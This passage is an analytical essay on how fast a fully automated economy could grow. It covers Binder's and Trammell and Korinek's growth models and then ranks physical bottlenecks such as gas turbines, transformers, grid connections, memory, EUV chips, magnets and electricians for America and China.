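But this applies only once rapid growth is under way. In Binder's model of the transition, American energy output has not doubled two years after full automation. With half-year building delays and 50 per cent saving, manufacturing would take about four and a half years to grow from 15 to 33 if it grew in step with energy. Machinery output would grow sooner, so the wait for some weapons might be shorter. Even so, America would need to automate its industry years before China, and The Economist's leader argues that Chinese models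 are not far behind.

A small starting stock of automated factories is less of a handicap than it seems. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of American GDP into a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests all its own output. If they invest 13 per cent of GDP a year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from the automated industry's own output. This is encouraging for a country with few factories, but twelve years is too long for most military purposes.

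### Better techniques and longer waits

Later in the series, Binder drops the assumption that techniques are fixed. An automated mine needs no canteen or driver's cabs, and an automated company needs far fewer offices. AI could also run average plants more like the best ones. Firms might prefer cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is poor value if the economy doubles every year.

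Cheap robot labour could even make old techniques worth using again. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton of steel. If robots replaced those people, steelmakers could expand faster using the old technique. Binder's central estimate, which assumes only existing and past techniques, is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

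At these speeds, delays matter more. Suppose each machine makes A new machines a year, each new machine takes T years to come into use, and none wear out. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = A × e^(−g × T)

With A at 0.8 and a half-year delay, growth is about 0.6. Doubling A to 1.6 raises growth only to about 1.0. So as AI makes machines more productive, each further gain adds less to growth unless AI also shortens lead times (the time from ordering a machine, part or plant to having it in use).

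The faster estimates depend on optimistic lead times. Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and cuts building times to the shortest yet achieved. He also leaves out the years-long queues for some equipment, on the grounds that they don't reflect how long the equipment takes to make. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy already growing in the ideal proportions, but a country starting now would have to wait in those queues.

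### Automating production and automating research

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots could double in about a year, which is close to Binder's results. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates assume full automation and Davidson commented on Binder's work before publication. The number of robots is also a poor measure of industrial growth. In Binder's model of the transition, it rises from almost zero to tens of millions within a few years, while energy output takes years to double.

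Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economists' models and found that automating production has more certain effects than automating research. In their simplest model of automated production,

Y = AK + BL

where K is machines, L is people, and A and B are how much each machine and person produces. They describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Because machines can fully replace people, output grows exponentially even if A never improves. If A also rises, the growth rate itself rises.

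Only the production of capital goods has to be automated for factories to multiply. Consumer services could still depend on people, in which case consumption might grow slowly while industry grew fast. This matters for military production because a country can expand its steelworks and arms factories without automating services such as hairdressing.

Suppose instead that AI automates research but production still depends on people. Ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances, so in the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, long-run technological progress depends on population growth. With typical estimates, automating research speeds up progress temporarily, then leaves the long-run rate at half the population growth rate instead of a third.

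Automated research could have much larger effects if its returns diminished more slowly. Research on computer chips and software has historically had far higher returns than average, so growth driven by those fields could accelerate without limit. Automated research might also speed up the development of robots that automate production. But for a country short of factories, inventions alone are a less reliable source of rapid growth than machines that can make more machines.

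Trammell and Korinek show that the permanent ceiling on output returns if production needs a fixed natural resource and σ between that resource and everything else is below 1. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but growth depends on technical progress again. If the resource receives 5 per cent of income, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so technical progress of 1 per cent a year produces long-run growth of 20 per cent a year, well below Binder's rates. When labour is the fixed input and receives two-thirds of income, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

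### Where the assumptions could fail

The most important assumption is that full automation will happen. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth implicitly predict that it will not, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". He may be right, but robots in 2026 were still far from doing every job in a factory, let alone in the mines and power stations that supply it.

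Binder replies that a few missing tasks would make little difference, because workers displaced from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model gave a figure of only 3.6-fold for the same 5 per cent of tasks, because it held the supply of those tasks fixed. The result depends on whether displaced workers can do the remaining work. If that work were toolmaking, and only a quarter of the workforce could learn it, production could grow only fivefold.

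A second problem is that averages for whole sectors can hide a shortage of a single part. Input–output tables measure purchases in dollars, so a cheap but essential part has almost no weight. The American factories that lost their Japanese parts in 2011 belonged to sectors that, on average, had plenty of parts. Binder's tables have 398 sectors, but his figures for how much equipment each sector needs come from only about 70 broader industries. Greater detail has so far raised his estimates slightly. Under emergency running, they rose from 0.71 with 71 sectors to 0.79 with 398. But neither version could show a shortage of one kind of gearbox, or of the advanced chips that some of Binder's critics worry about.

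Changes in prices matter less than changes in techniques. If steel became twice as expensive, a machine would still need the same four tonnes, and the economy could grow just as fast. But mines may need more equipment as they turn to poorer ores, and factories may need less as they produce in larger volumes.

Weak-link models treat production somewhat like a pipeline, in which the slowest stage limits everything. The forum post *the economy is a graph not a pipeline* (2026) argues that the economy is a network, and that a group of industries can grow without waiting for the others to become more productive, as long as it can buy what it needs from them. For example, a group of robot factories and their suppliers that used 1 per cent of a country's copper could double in size six times, by which point it would use 64 per cent, even if copper production never grew. The group would have to outbid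 other users for the copper.

One commenter on the post replied that the network is densely connected, since almost every industry depends on steel, concrete or copper wire, directly or through its suppliers. The slowest essential industry would then limit growth after all. The two views probably apply at different times. A small automated sector can buy from the existing economy, but once it uses most of the copper or electricity, it has to expand those industries too. Binder's transition follows this pattern, with machinery output doubling in months and energy output in years.

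Losing access to imports could also slow growth. Binder's maximum rates are for a closed economy, and he assumes that America could make the goods it now imports as easily as similar goods it already makes. In the model of the transition, existing trade continues. Neither calculation covers a country that suddenly loses its supply of magnets or precision screws and has to learn to make them, the situation that would matter most in a conflict between America and China.

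Binder expects attempts to stop an industrial explosion to fail. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and a country that refused the robots would fall behind its rivals. This competition would be powerful, but governments could make it harder for investors to move by restricting exports of the necessary machines. China and America both restricted trade in robots in 2026, before robots had much effect on industrial output.

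Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". For example, Binder calculates that the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free, but it actually grew by only a few per cent a year because labour could not be manufactured.

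## Which physical input would run short first

Even if robots could do every job, they would have to start with today's supply of turbines, chips, gearboxes and copper. Industry would run short of some of these much sooner than others. If new factories can outbid every other buyer of an input, the time until they run short of it is

years until shortage = ln(supply / need) / (growth of need − growth of supply)

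where supply and need are today's yearly amounts. Suppose new factories use a tenth of the transformers a country can get. Their need doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 0.69, while supply grows at 0.10. The factories run short after 3.9 years. If a new transformer plant takes three years to build, somebody has to start one within about ten months. A design that halved the number of transformers in each factory would postpone the shortage by 14 months. When need grows this fast, a single improvement in design gives a country more time to build capacity but doesn't remove the need for it.

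The number of suppliers also matters. If an input has many, buyers can usually turn to the others when a fire or an export ban cuts one off, but if it has only one, the same event may stop production.

### Turbines, transformers and power lines

In Binder's model of the transition, American energy output doubles in a little over four years. The United States generates an average of about 500 GW of electricity, so doubling that would take another 500 GW running around the clock. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, plans to make 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030. At that rate, it would need about 17 years to supply the extra 500 GW by itself.

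GE Vernova also has a long queue for its turbines. Its firm orders and reserved production slots reached 122 GW in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova* (2026). MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would leave it effectively sold out through 2032. Customers spend most of their wait in this queue, so a government could get turbines for arms factories sooner by moving those orders to the front, though this would make other buyers wait longer.

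Data centres are only part of the reason for these queues. They account for about 9 per cent of the €164 billion of unfilled orders at Siemens Energy, another of the three turbine makers, according to TASR's *Zisk koncernu Siemens Energy sa viac ako zdvojnásobil* (2026). New factories would join a queue of power companies from around the world.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also slow to arrive. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* cites a Bloomberg report that American buyers waited 24 to 30 months for high-power models before 2020 and now wait up to five years. The International Energy Agency estimates an average wait of two to three years, according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, which is compatible with some buyers waiting five.

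A new power line takes even longer, four to eight years in rich countries, as the IEA reported in 2025. Part of the delay is administrative, because grid operators must study each request to connect. In Texas, large users had requested over 230 GW of connections by January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but their requests still take up the operator's time. Particle News' *IEA Says the Age of Electricity Has Arrived* reports the IEA's finding that better rules and advanced technology could allow over 1,000 of the 2,500 GW of projects waiting worldwide to connect quickly. Grid connection is one of the best opportunities for AI to make up for missing equipment, since software can speed up the studies and help existing lines carry more power.

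Some data-centre developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. In the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counts 47 GW of planned gas projects at American data centres. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that such sites need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they use. A developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection therefore needs more turbines, which are also scarce.

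### What has delayed data centres

In the data-centre boom, even buyers with a great deal of money have run into physical shortages. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. Yet the research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the American data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Of the at least 16 GW due that year, only about 5 GW was under construction.

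Many news reports repeated this forecast, so they are not independent evidence. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) covered it in February, and in July Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) again reported possible delays of up to 50 per cent. Some of the projects were probably never realistic. A data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so one due in December that had not been started by spring was already late.

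Despite the delays, the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. That is a growth rate of about 0.73 a year, close to what Binder calculates for a fully automated economy running in emergency conditions. Such fast growth was possible because data centres of all kinds use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and could take equipment from other buyers. The whole of industry could not expand in this way at once.

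Higher spending relieved some shortages better than others. In 2025 a shortage of advanced packaging, the last stage of chip production, limited the supply of AI servers. By early 2026 the IEA considered the bottleneck to be high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, so the packaging shortage had probably eased. Buyers of AI servers got more memory partly by outbidding makers of phones and computers. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites an analyst's estimate that memory costs have risen roughly fivefold since early 2025. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimates that the whole chip market was growing by only 11 per cent in constant dollars, so much of the extra spending went into higher prices.

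Imports helped ease the transformer shortage, but waits remained long. America bought more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* (2026). A conflict with China would put these imports at risk. Spending more has been slowest to ease the shortage of gas turbines, where it has mostly secured places in the queue and raised prices. GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10 to 20 per cent more than a year earlier.

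Local opposition is another obstacle to building data centers, and better AI cannot easily overcome it. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists it alongside shortages of equipment and skilled workers. After the November midterm elections, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate that 191 GW of planned American capacity faced new risks.

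New factories need many of the same turbines, transformers and electricians as data centres. If a country short of factories builds more data centres to get better AI, it may therefore delay the new factories.

### Chips, memory and lithography machines

The most advanced chips depend on unusually few suppliers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print their finest patterns. ASML ships roughly 50 a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), which also says that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls 90 per cent of the most advanced chip production. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

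Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* summarises an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. He estimates that making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines. At that rate, 50 new machines making only Rubin chips would add about 14 GW to yearly chip production.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory allows at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2030, at about 200 GW a year. Even that limit would allow eight times the yearly output that memory allows now.

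Chip makers also depend on materials that cost little, such as helium. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the Middle East conflict of 2026 damaged its plants. No other material cools and cleans chip-making equipment as well, according to the IEA. Chip makers kept producing by using their stocks and buying from other suppliers, but these measures would not work indefinitely.

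### Can a small industry hold up a large one?

A commenter on Binder's first post suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The commenter still thought rapid growth likely, but doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip capacity. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the broad sectors he used might hide a shortage.

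Chip factories are affordable if they make up a small share of all capital, but they still take years to build. Suppose every new machine needs one chip, and chip factories are 2 per cent of all capital. Suppose also that the rest of industry can double every year, while a new chip factory takes three years to build and those already under construction will raise chip output by 20 per cent a year. After three years, industry could build eight times as many machine bodies as at the start, but it would have chips for only 1.7 times as many. Spending more today couldn't raise chip output before then, because any new factory would still be under construction.

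Binder's reply works better for an economy that planned ahead. If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, it must order enough chip capacity for an economy eight times its present size. Even if it pays for the factories when it orders them, they tie up only about 14 per cent of its capital rather than 2 per cent. Binder is therefore probably right about an economy already growing steadily, but the commenter has the stronger case for the first few years.

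The number of chips each AI worker needs matters even more. In Binder's central estimate, a server that draws about 12 kW replaces 130 workers. The 25 GW of servers that memory makers can support would then replace about 270 million workers a year, more than the entire American workforce. But his figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power to replace each worker, the same servers would replace only 2.7 million, and chips would be among the first inputs to run short.

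Another commenter asked whether the concern was about the most advanced chips or all chips. Many of the chips that control motors and read sensors can be made without EUV machines. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore limit AI computation more than the production of robot bodies and machine tools.

### Machine tools, magnets and electricians

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, including the parts of other machine tools. Standard machines take weeks to arrive and specialised ones can take more than a year, according to Binder. Machinery as a whole expands quickly in his model, but precision screws and gears, which come from a few German, Japanese and Chinese companies, could still run short. There is no good public measure of these suppliers' spare capacity, so machine tools are the hardest input to rank.

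Magnets are a problem mainly for countries that cannot rely on China. If China cut off supplies, American robot makers could run short within weeks or months, depending on their stocks. Building a new processing plant would take much longer.

The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, and training a new one usually takes four or five years of apprenticeship, about as long as the wait for a gas turbine. Builders can save labour by assembling wiring and switchgear in a factory and installing them in large sections, much as the wartime shipyards did with hulls. AI could also guide less experienced workers, although licensing rules and the danger of high voltages limit what these workers can do.

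The table compares these inputs. Apart from magnets and copper, the figures are mostly for America or the world as a whole.

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Time to get more | Suppliers | How design can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova already selling slots for 2030 to 2032 | About 5 years for a new order | Three main makers | Solar power with batteries |
| Transformers | Imports rising, waits still long | 2 to 3 years, sometimes 5 | Several countries, including China | Standard models, better use of existing ones |
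| Grid connections | 2,500 GW of projects waiting worldwide | 4 to 8 years if a new line is needed | Usually one local operator | Cutting power use at busy times |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year | About 2 years for a factory | Three main makers | AI models that need less memory |
| Advanced chips | About 50 new EUV machines a year | 2 years or more for a factory | ASML for the machines, mainly TSMC for the chips | More efficient AI, older chips for simple tasks |
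| Machine tools and precision parts | No good public figure | Weeks to over a year | Many for ordinary tools, few for the most precise parts | Fewer and simpler parts |
| Rare-earth magnets | About 90% of processing in China | Years for a processing plant | One dominant country | Heavier motors without rare earths |
| Copper | Ore grades falling slowly | Often a decade or more for a mine | Many countries | Aluminium in place of copper |
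| Electricians | About 800,000 in America | 4 to 5 years of training | Mostly local workers | Factory-made wiring sections |

### Ores and oil

Over longer periods, rapid growth could also use up the best natural resources. This would raise the cost of most metals only modestly. Binder worries most about copper. He estimates that an economy five times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.25 per cent copper, half today's typical grade, and would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable carrying the same current is thicker but weighs about half as much. Binder calculates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

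Oil is a tighter limit. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels, roughly a third of all the oil people have ever extracted. Making the economy four times as large with the same methods would require three more such stocks and 1,500 billion barrels, about as much oil as remains recoverable. The one-third share is a rough estimate, and Binder says the appendix it comes from was written with heavy help from AI and is less polished than his main text.

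The calculation shows that a much larger economy could not use oil as today's does, but could use natural gas, coal or electricity instead. Binder thinks a fully electric economy would grow more slowly at first because solar and nuclear power need more equipment. Grilo notes in his introduction to an interview with Binder that Binder does not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

### The order for America and China

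In the first two years, a country can get some extra output by running existing factories at night, when the grid usually has power to spare. If America expanded production beyond that, it would probably run short of grid connections, transformers and electricians first, with memory limiting the number of AI systems. We can be fairly confident about this because data centres already face these shortages. If China stopped exporting magnets and precision parts, the lack of them could become America's tightest limit almost immediately.

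China has much less trouble with electricity. It is the world's largest maker of electrical equipment and added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, compared with about 50 GW in America. China runs short of advanced chips and memory first, because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and the best foreign AI chips. Chinese chip makers can print fairly advanced chips by using older machines several times on each layer, but this takes more machine time. So although China has plenty of factory equipment, it may lack some of the computing needed to run its factories with AI.

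Over two to five years, America would most likely run short of power stations and transmission lines first. Chip factories come next, and would come first if AI needed far more computing than Binder assumes. China would probably still be short of the most advanced chips, unless it developed its own EUV machines. Confidence in these forecasts is only moderate, because governments could speed up permits or pay for extra turbine and transformer factories well before orders justified them.

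After five years, both countries could have built more of almost everything in the table. The limits would then depend on how much of the building robots could do, and any ranking is little better than a guess. Energy is the most plausible input to run short first, since expanding it takes so much equipment. A blockade would make oil and iron ore a more serious problem for China, which imports most of both, than for America, the world's largest oil producer.
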